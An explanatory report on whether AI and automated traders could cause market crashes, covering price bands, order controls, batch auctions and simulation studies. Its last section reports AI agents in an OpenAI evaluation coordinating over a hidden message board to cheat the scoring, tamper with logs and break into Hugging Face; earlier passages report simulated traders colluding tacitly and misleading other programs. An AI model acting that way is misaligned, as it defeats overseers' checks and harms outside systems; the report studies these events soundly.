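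The exchanges expect these bands to affect very little trading. They examined data from one private overnight venue and counted securities whose prices moved at least 18%, a threshold they chose because the venue already rejected orders beyond 20%. On average, about one security a day moved that far, and none were in the S&P 500. A share could fall by 9%, as the pound did during quiet trading hours in October 2016, without reaching the overnight limit.

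There are still no price bands between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. or between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., because the overnight rule ends at 4 a.m. and the daytime rule covers only 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The exchanges deliberately left the early morning without bands because many companies publish their results then and prices may have good reason to move a long way. But the period just after 4 p.m. is one of the two times of day when Henrichs and colleagues found the most sub-second crashes.

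The overnight bands are temporary. The exchanges plan to study the first months of trading and propose bands that move with the market, possibly narrower and with different widths for large and small companies. They aim to have these in place by the fourth quarter of 2027.

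## What order controls and slower trading rules achieved

Price bands and trading halts respond to prices that are already moving. Brokers can act earlier by checking orders before sending them to an exchange, and exchanges can delay orders or match them in groups. There is good evidence about how order checks fail, some about how slower trading affects costs, and very little about whether either measure makes extreme events rarer.

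### Checks before an order reaches an exchange

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct connections to exchanges. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, these firms need controls that block three kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit
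- orders with a price or size outside set limits
- orders that look like duplicates

The rule leaves the actual numbers to each firm, whose chief executive has to certify the controls every year.

In the first section's invented order book, a sale of 1,200 shares lowered the price from $50.00 to $49.55. A size check would probably let this order through, since it is worth only about $60,000. But a price check that blocked sales more than 0.5% below the best buy price would stop part of it. The first 1,000 shares would sell at $49.90 or higher, and the last 200 would stay unsold.

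The same check doesn't prevent the fall in the first section's second example, in which market makers cancel their orders and three small sales lower the price just as far. Each sale passes because it trades at the best buy price at that moment. Real limits can also be much looser than 0.5%. Knight Capital, the firm in the SEC's case, used 9.5%, while a fall of 0.8% is enough to count as an ultrafast extreme event.

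A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A manual switch is too slow for a sub-second crash but can end a longer malfunction. An automatic switch is fast enough, but it removes the firm's buy orders along with the faulty ones. On 6 May 2010, many firms' automatic pauses removed their buy orders at about the same time.

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch. Firms also have to test their algorithms away from the live market, check that the algorithms can cope with stressed conditions, and limit how much a new algorithm can trade at first. But each firm tests only its own algorithms, so the tests can miss crashes caused by interactions between different firms' algorithms.

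Another US rule deals with placeholder quotes, such as the one-cent bids that traded on 6 May 2010. Since December 2010, market makers with a duty to quote have had to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the market's best price, which is 8% for large companies during most of the day. If the best buy price is $50, a market maker has to bid at least $46. But the rule doesn't require a bid for many shares, so an order book can be as thin as before. Its effect on extreme prices is hard to isolate because trading halts for individual stocks began in the same year.

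### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC traced the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares had traded, and did not test Power Peg again.
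2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete.
4. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. These then started Power Peg too.

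In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By then, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

Knight's trades averaged about 99 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have stopped them. Knight needed an automatic limit on its total position. It had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unexplained trades were collecting, but the router kept sending orders after the account passed it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately. Even if the positions had grown a tenth as fast, the stop would have taken effect in less than ten seconds.

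Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once the trouble started, staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, according to an SEC (2013) announcement. The episode shows that one faulty program can move dozens of prices without crowding. It was far slower than a sub-second crash, and a kill switch with clear instructions could have ended it within minutes.

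### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value, which created orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows them through the bank's systems:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
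| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Limits on single orders blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's systems stopped about 94% of the value, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sale, but the sale was probably the main cause, because it was comparable in size to the $1.9 billion of futures that the mutual fund company sold as prices fell on 6 May 2010, and a UK public holiday had probably left order books thinner than usual.

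The controls that relied on the trader all failed. A window listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could override all except the firm blocks without scrolling down. The trader also checked the total in a field that should have shown about $444 billion. Because a price feed was down, the field multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

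Two automatic controls were missing or too loose. The London desk had no firm limit on the total value of a group of orders, although Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The FCA concluded that this limit would have stopped the entire sale. Another control suspended a share's orders once its price moved 15%, but it caught only eight orders on the day. The bank had raised this threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it.

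Human monitoring did no better. The desk on duty was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, then needed more than three minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders. A second team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation.

The trader had time to notice only because the execution algorithm was spreading the sale over the rest of the day. If it had sold at full speed, far more of the shares could have been sold before anyone reacted. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

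Both cases became public because controls failed. An order that a broker blocks never reaches the trading record, so nobody outside the firms can count the crashes that such checks prevent. The checks have not ended sub-second crashes, since Henrichs and colleagues found hundreds in both 2014 and 2021, when the market access rule was already in force.

### Races for outdated prices

Proposals to slow trading mostly aim to stop races in which market makers try to cancel outdated orders before other traders can trade against those orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange using nine weeks of the exchange's messages from 2015. The messages include failed attempts, which ordinary order-book records omit, so they show the losers of a race as well as the winner.

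The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to trade at or cancel the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts also had to be so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. They found that:

- A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average gap was 79 microseconds.
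- Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, although they took up only 0.043 seconds of the day per share.
- Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2.

These races are direct evidence of crowding, but nearly all of them are harmless. The 350 or so companies in the study had a combined total of about 71,000 races a day. Using a strict definition, Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues had found only 40 flash events over 18 months in the UK's 350 largest companies.

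In races between trading programs, over 90% of the attempts to trade were limit orders that expire at once if they can't trade at the stated price, so the losers don't push the price any further. A crash would require the programs to keep selling at lower and lower prices, as they do in the crowding that Johnson and colleagues modelled. Races give no evidence of that crowding.

Races still make trading more expensive, because market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that eliminating these losses would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

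### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Suppose a market maker wants to cancel an outdated buy order while four equally fast firms want to sell to it. An exchange with continuous trading handles messages one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to remove this problem. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at one price. The market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, the four sellers have to compete on price, because arriving first no longer helps. *Optimal auction duration* (2019) cites an estimate that the interval must be at least about 100 milliseconds.

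A speed bump delays orders without grouping them. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, as Aldridge (2026) notes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. A delay that is the same for everyone doesn't change whose order arrives first. The delay helps because it gives IEX time to update orders that it reprices automatically.

A delay this short would do little to interrupt a crash. If programs on IEX reacted to one another 100 times in a row, the speed bump would add 35 milliseconds in total. The delay would have to be thousands of times as long for a person to step in.

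### Taiwan's switch and trading costs

The best evidence on batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The switch came at the start of the pandemic, so researchers have to separate its effect from that of a worldwide market crisis.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar South Korean ones. Its main test left out February to April 2020. Market makers' losses from price moves just after a trade rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. But their other costs and profits fell, so trading immediately cost only 5.1% more. The cost did not change for the least-traded third of the companies. If the Taiwanese result is typical, auctions would save much less than 17%.

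Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, while volatility fell by 18% and trading volume rose by 15%. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in continuous trading.

The last two figures are too high because they come from subtracting one percentage change from another. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, so Taiwan's volume rose by 8% relative to Hong Kong's. Calculated the same way, the relative fall in volatility is 16%. Hong Kong was also a poor match, since its two-minute volatility was only about a fifth of Taiwan's before the switch. The comparison with individually matched Korean companies is more convincing.

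Smaller companies may have gained from the switch. Aldridge summarizes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who found better liquidity and more accurate prices in small and medium-sized companies, with faster traders getting more of the benefit. This is consistent with the Korean comparison, which covered only large companies. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that overall market quality improved when Taiwan cut the auction interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014.

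In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading, and *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that their use grew between 2022 and 2025. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites Zhang and Ibikunle's finding that sub-second auctions reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders but widened spreads.

These auctions are unlikely to provide an independent price during a crash. The EU's securities regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from other markets, according to Aldridge. If the price collapses on the main exchange, the prices of most orders in the auction will fall too.

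### Whether auctions make crashes milder

An auction limits a crash only if new buyers arrive before the auction takes place. Suppose the 1,200-share sale enters the first section's invented order book during an auction interval. If no other orders arrive, the auction price is $49.55, the highest price at which all 1,200 shares find buyers. The price falls as far as it did in continuous trading, and the seller receives $426 less because every share sells at $49.55. If someone adds an order to buy 400 shares at $49.96 during the interval, all 1,200 shares sell at $49.96 and the price falls by only 0.08%.

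Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, replayed real orders for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006, with auctions at fixed intervals instead of continuous trading. The share price crashed twice in that period, each time falling and recovering by more than 3% within 15 minutes. With an auction every second, prices and trades were nearly the same as in continuous trading, even just before a trading halt on one of the crash days. With an auction every minute, the crashes were significantly less severe.

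The replay assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under different rules, which is doubtful for auctions a minute apart. Short-term traders, who normally end the day holding almost nothing, would have ended it with positions 3.5 to 5.7 times as large relative to how much they traded. They would have had to change their strategies or stop trading, and either could have made the order book thinner or thicker.

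The result also comes from one company and two crashes that lasted minutes. One-second auctions might work better in a sub-second crash than they did in the replay, because trading programs could send new buy orders before the next auction. Nobody seems to have tested this on real orders.

Taiwan's switch from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading doesn't show whether slower trading prevents sub-second crashes. The studies of it measured ordinary volatility, and their results conflict. Indriawan and colleagues found that the daily price range grew by 5.4% relative to South Korea, while Citadel Securities found that two-minute volatility fell. Comparing the number of ultrafast extreme events before and after the switch would be meaningless, because five-second auctions can't produce the ten price changes in 1.5 seconds that such an event requires. Under the auctions, even a steep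 fall would have been recorded as a single step from one auction to the next.

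## Experiments with learning and language-model traders

The simulated traders described so far mostly follow rules that a researcher fixed in advance. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used programs that learn by trial and error, or language models that reason about each trade. These experiments are better evidence on whether AI agents would crowd into the same trades than on how fast a crash would unfold, because each step represents an hour, a day or a round of no particular length. Most of the simulated markets also use a formula to turn orders into price changes, so they have no order book that could become thin.

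### How alike language models trade

When traders' errors are independent, the errors partly cancel as more traders join the market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether language models' errors cancel in this way. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, five times each. They subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left.

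The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more models would lower the variance, but never below 0.010, so the models shared about half of the variation. More capable models were more alike, but coming from the same company had no detectable effect on how alike two models were.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. All 21 pairs come from the same seven models, so the usual statistical tests overstate the certainty. The shared part is not necessarily error, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and two sensible traders would respond to those in similar ways.

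The researchers then ran 100-round markets in which one of three language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models.

In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to use a lower figure. With these comments, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large when all the traders were language models as when all were random traders. This is unsurprising, since every agent received the same false instruction. Each market had only one family of models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have priced more accurately.

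### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a future in which AI agents manage the savings of millions of clients. The simulated agents are not language models, but Kohli used Ross and colleagues' estimate to decide how similar their opinions should be. The correlation between two agents' opinions is:

(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

- h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli assumes 0.4.
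- ρ is the share of the rest that all companies' models have in common, about 0.48.
- H is the chance that two agents use the same company's model. It is 0.66 if agents are as concentrated as chatbot use was in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of it.

The correlation is 0.49, so a very large group of agents behaves like 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent investors, and adding another million clients doesn't change that. If every agent used a different company's model, the number would rise only to 3.5, because the models have features in common.

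The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on h, which no one has measured directly. For values of h from 0.2 to 0.9, the range Kohli tries elsewhere in the paper, the formula gives between 1.5 and 12 independent investors.

Opinions are only one reason for these agents to trade. Half of them also cut their holdings when recent volatility passes a set level, and 30% halve their holdings once a client is down 15% from the previous peak. Such rules can feed on themselves:

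total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the further fall that each 1% fall causes through automatic selling. The arithmetic is the same as for the branching ratio, so a κ of 0.5 turns a 1% fall into a 2% fall. κ grows with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of agents with selling rules, and the effect of each sale on the price.

In the simulation, however, this multiplier had little effect. Even in a harsher version, where every agent had selling rules and agents managed 20% of the market, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger. The estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's price change, so it may miss slower ones. But most of the selling seems to have come from agents responding to the same outside turmoil at the same time, rather than to one another.

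Kohli tested safeguards by their effect on extreme index losses, meaning the five-day fall caused by the agents that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. With agents managing 5% of the market, the changes were:

| Safeguard | Change in extreme index loss | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model companies | +0.2% | 5 |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client (h = 0.8) | +6% | 3 |
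| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% | 4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | 6 |
| A limit on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% | 4 |
| Different selling rules for different agents | −52% | 6 |
| The last three together | −63% | 4 |

Varying the selling rules alone produced most of the combined reduction. If one agent sells when volatility reaches 15% and another waits until 20%, they don't both sell on the same day.

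More varied opinions didn't help because an opinion in this model is mostly a preference for one company's shares over another's. An agent that prefers Apple to Ford buys Apple and sells Ford, which leaves the index roughly unchanged. The result would probably be different if language models tended to agree that the whole market was about to fall.

In one of Kohli's own tests, diversity also protected the index against a failure at one company. A false pessimistic signal that reached only that company's models lowered the index by 1.05% when the company served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it served 10%.

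Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents managing 10% of the market, and the agents deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. But the real 2020 prices already reflected sales by funds with similar volatility rules, so the replay may count some of that selling twice. The model also has no market makers or arbitrageurs who might anticipate the agents' sales.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, argue mathematically for a hard limit on the total orders from agents that share a model, because poisoned data could trigger them all at once. Kohli simulated a similar limit on total trading, and its drawbacks depended on how strict it was. The strictest version cut extreme losses by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

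### Three kinds of learning trader

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used this method to train three kinds of trader on two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded the "rational" trader for steady returns, the "manipulator" for trading often, and the "herd-follower" for holding more after prices had risen.

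Herd-followers had the most frequent hourly losses above 2%, but their bad spells were short. Manipulators had the fewest, and theirs lasted longest.

These losses measure the traders' own performance, not their effect on a market. Each trader learned alone from historical prices that its orders could not move, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market. The researchers judged the results by eye from one training run per setup, although elsewhere the paper mentions averages over five runs. Two of the rational traders learned never to invest.

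The theoretical companion paper by Aldridge (2026), *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, lets trades move the price:

price change = β × direction of the last change + news

β is positive if most traders follow the last move and negative if most trade against it. When β is as large as the typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average. If the same number of traders lean against the last move instead, it lasts 1.2. Yet the two markets have exactly the same volatility and trading volume, so a regulator who watches only those would miss the difference.

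The herd-followers' short bad spells are also misleading. Aldridge proves that a simple herd-follower can't have more than two bad periods in a row, whatever prices do, because it sells half of its maximum holding after each fall. But its selling prolongs the fall for everyone else.

A regulator can detect herding by counting how often a price change is in the same direction as the previous one. If herding moves the price a tenth as much as a typical piece of news does, about 2,700 periods are enough to detect it with 95% confidence, as long as traders don't change their behaviour in the meantime. That is more than ten years of daily prices, but only 45 minutes of prices taken every second.

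The model also predicts what profit-seeking agents would do when a herd is already trading. Joining the herd is profitable if the fee is low enough, and trading against it loses money on average, so learning agents end up either all joining or all staying out. Market makers trade against the herd because they earn the spread. But once enough agents have joined, the market makers all leave at once, and they return only after the number of joiners falls well below the level that drove them out. Paying market makers for each trade makes a sudden exit less likely. A uniform fee can't make other agents trade against the herd.

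This resembles how fast traders withdrew in the London data, but it follows from assumptions about how orders move prices, not from market observations. The period could be a millisecond or a day.

### Coordination without agreement

A trader with private information about an asset's value has a reason to hold back, because a large order moves the price and reveals that information. If all informed traders hold back more than they would under competition, they earn more at other people's expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simulated reinforcement-learning traders can reach this outcome without communicating. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the traders may learn to punish anyone who trades too aggressively, or they may share a bias in how they learn.

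Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested which of these was at work in a market with two informed traders. Competing traders would each order 0.71 units for every unit of difference between the asset's value and its average. Traders in a cartel would each order 0.53 units and earn 12.5% more. Traders using Q-learning, which keeps a running score for every possible action, placed orders 86% of the way from the competitive size to the cartel size.

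Tran and Yu then made a copy of the running market and forced one trader in the copy to order more for a single period. The other trader never reacted, and the extra order made money, so no threat of punishment was deterring the traders from cheating on a cartel. Random orders from other traders had made aggressive trading look bad early on, and the learners had stopped trying it. This bias disappeared when the researchers also let them learn from actions they had not taken. With much less random trading, the other trader did respond weakly, which leaves open the possibility of collusion through punishment, but cheating was still profitable.

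Language models that traded from a prompt alone also did not punish. In 24 tests where they could see each other's orders, no response differed significantly from zero.

The word "collusion" understates how much the shared bias matters for crashes. Programs that learn in the same way can come to behave the same way without watching one another, and an investigator would find no messages between them. In these experiments the shared behaviour is caution, which distorts prices but does not empty an order book.

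Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found a similar bias with a more dangerous result in *Ex Machina*. Their simulated investors can stay in a mutual fund or withdraw, and staying becomes less attractive as others leave. When the fund had a small risk of default, Q-learning investors withdrew far too often, causing a run even when the fund was sound. A few bad experiences had taught them to avoid staying, and they rarely tried it again.

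In other experiments, learning agents take advantage of simpler traders. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduces research in which informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a learning trader that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its profit by about 50%.

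### Herding, runs and bubbles

Language models seem less likely than people to copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see the trading history. They replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the results. The models traded on their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hint because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did, they usually traded against the trend.

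Two variations of the experiment gave less reassuring results. When the prompt explained how to maximize profit, as a trading firm's prompt probably would, the models became more willing to follow others when that made sense. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions.

Agents can also crowd into the same trade without copying each other. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same hint to buy, they will all buy even if each ignores the others. Hansen and Lee gave the models private hints, so their experiment measures copying but not this kind of crowding.

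The language models in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment sometimes behaved too differently from one another. When the fund was clearly strong or clearly weak, they all made the same correct choice. In between, the best choice depends on what the others will do, and models with identical prompts guessed differently, so some withdrew and some stayed. They acted more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, because the estimates gave them a common way to reason about the others. Whether agents share a model, prompt or information therefore doesn't determine whether they will act alike.

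Results on price bubbles are just as mixed. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles. The models used less varied strategies than people and did not reliably produce large bubbles in single-model or mixed-model markets. But the survey of trading agents also cites laboratory markets in which GPT models produced bubble-like swings, and simulations in which traders with similar prompts made correlated trades. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of language models will form a bubble.

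*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studied a market of only AI traders, suggests that regulators could stabilize such markets through instructions in the agents' prompts. This safeguard would be easy to add, but the wording would matter a great deal. An instruction to sell after a 10% loss would protect one client, but if it were in every prompt, it would be the kind of shared selling rule that caused the damage in Kohli's simulation.

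### When the first offer wins

Speed can also matter in markets where nobody trades in microseconds. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated marketplace in which customers' AI assistants ask businesses for offers. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time, and the second and third offers often won only 0–7% of the time. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of booking agents, reports that a fast response has a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

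On a stock exchange, speed decides only between orders at the same price, so a slower trader can still win by offering a better price. Slower sellers had no such protection with the assistants, which often accepted an offer before a better one had arrived. Businesses that sell to them would have a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality or lower prices. This would be a more wasteful version of the races among high-frequency traders.

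The order in which businesses appeared in search results had a much smaller effect than the order in which their offers arrived. A simple remedy may be to collect offers for a few seconds and show them all together, much as a batch auction does with orders. The models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer.

### Diversity and the older crowding theory

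Johnson and colleagues' theory predicts that crowds shrink when agents have more distinct strategies. Kohli's simulation partly supports this, as long as a strategy means a rule for when to buy or sell. Extreme losses halved when agents had different selling rules, but using models from different companies had no effect because the agents kept the same selling rules.

The theory's simplest remedy is to add agents with random strategies. Kohli tested a similar but not identical change, randomly disturbing the opinions of every existing agent instead of adding new ones. This made agents trade about 11 times as much and raised extreme losses by 12%.

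A bigger difference is whether crowds break up by themselves. They should if traders can notice a crowd and switch sides, but language models may be bad at this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made much more similar choices than people did, even with no reward for matching. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, the models' choices stayed just as similar when the rewards favoured being different, whereas people's choices spread out.

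Trading against the crowd may not be profitable. The Minority Game rewards it immediately, but in Aldridge's model, a trader who buys while most others sell has to sell one period later, when the herd has usually pushed the price down further. The first trader to buy during a crash can lose money even if the price eventually recovers in full, and a program that learns from its losses will stop buying during crashes.

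## What is known about deployed AI agents and which market lessons apply

The traders in those experiments were all simulated. In real markets, AI agents still seem to place few orders without a person's approval. (An AI agent is a program built on a language model or another learned model that chooses and takes actions by itself.) Investigators have closely studied one case of many agents acting together, but it happened outside finance and did not look much like a market crash.

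### How far AI agents trade on their own

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, citing a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body (*Agents of change*, 2026). She added that firms' use of it could change quickly. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system, still considered the use of agents limited in the system's most important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

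More detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Business Quarter gives the share of firms that reported using agents with each degree of freedom:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
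| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms gave more than one answer. The survey covers financial services in general, so a firm whose agent answers customers' questions counts as much as one whose agent trades. It counts firms, not orders, although one large market maker can send more orders than hundreds of small firms.

A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict the 2%. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or 58% of all firms, gave the agents autonomy. The gap probably depends on what counts as autonomy, since 46% of the British firms had agents that could take at least some actions. In a global survey summarized in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, about 21% of firms had moved beyond pilot projects. None of these figures measures orders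 sent to an exchange, so the share of trading that AI agents do by themselves remains unclear.

Agents that only do research can still affect prices. Suppose analysts at 50 funds ask the same model about a company and it gives them all similar reasons to sell. Some funds sell within minutes, while others wait days for a committee's approval. All 50 funds still sell, but the delays spread out the selling, which may reduce losses. In Kohli's simulation, spreading each trade over five days reduced extreme index losses by about a quarter.

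### What the Bank of England fears

Breeden's main concern about trading was that agents might respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers and make a volatile market worse, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, has given similar warnings for longer. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, he explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading reports that he worried that "deep trading agents" might amplify outside shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect.

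In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was possible (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

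The 2024 warning already included two of those three harms, so the concern is older than the latest agents. The third harm has the most support from real markets. Fast traders in London cancelled their orders during sub-second crashes, and an AI agent with a similar job and similar risk limits would have the same reasons to do so, even without colluding with anyone or misunderstanding its instructions.

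The FPC is also worried that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter. In an invented example, 200,000 customers of a small bank have £5,000 each in savings, and each has an agent that checks every hour for a better rate. If a rival bank raises its rate, the agents could move the full £1 billion within the hour. If people had to move the money themselves, perhaps 1% would do it in the first week, and the bank would lose £10 million.

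These agents could cause a sudden outflow of deposits even if they checked rates only once an hour, which is very slow by stock exchange standards. Banks rely on customers forgetting to check and putting off the paperwork, which agents never do. Some financial institutions already restrict third-party agents' access to customer accounts. This protects the institutions from a sudden outflow, but it also stops the agents from getting customers a better rate.

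### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company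 noze, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hiding the solutions more securely would not deter an agent with that goal.

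These events were slow by market standards. If all 70,000 messages fell within the seven days, there was one about every nine seconds. The public feed for US shares carried nearly 14 times as many as all 70,000 in its busiest second in early 2024. A person who needed half a minute to read each message would have fallen behind, but a team of about a dozen working in shifts could have read everything. People had time to detect the coordination if they knew about the message board or had software that looked for contact between isolated agents.

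At least one agent recognized that another agent was probably behind malicious uploads and decided not to take part, according to the investigators' full report, which quotes its reasoning. It would be easy to give agents a way to report such suspicions, but a single refusal is little reason to rely on it when 700 other agents joined in.

A price cascade can happen without a plan, whereas the agents at OpenAI exchanged ideas and built on them over several days. Most crashes also reverse because a falling price eventually attracts buyers, but no similar force made cheating less attractive as more agents joined.

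A cascade and the break-in call for different checks. In a cascade, every order may be one that the exchange would normally accept. The break-in included actions forbidden to any agent, so a control on each agent could in principle have stopped it, much as a broker's control can stop a single faulty order. In both cases, though, people had treated the agents as separate when a shared channel connected them. Testing one agent alone in a sandbox would not have shown what 1,200 would do once they could communicate.

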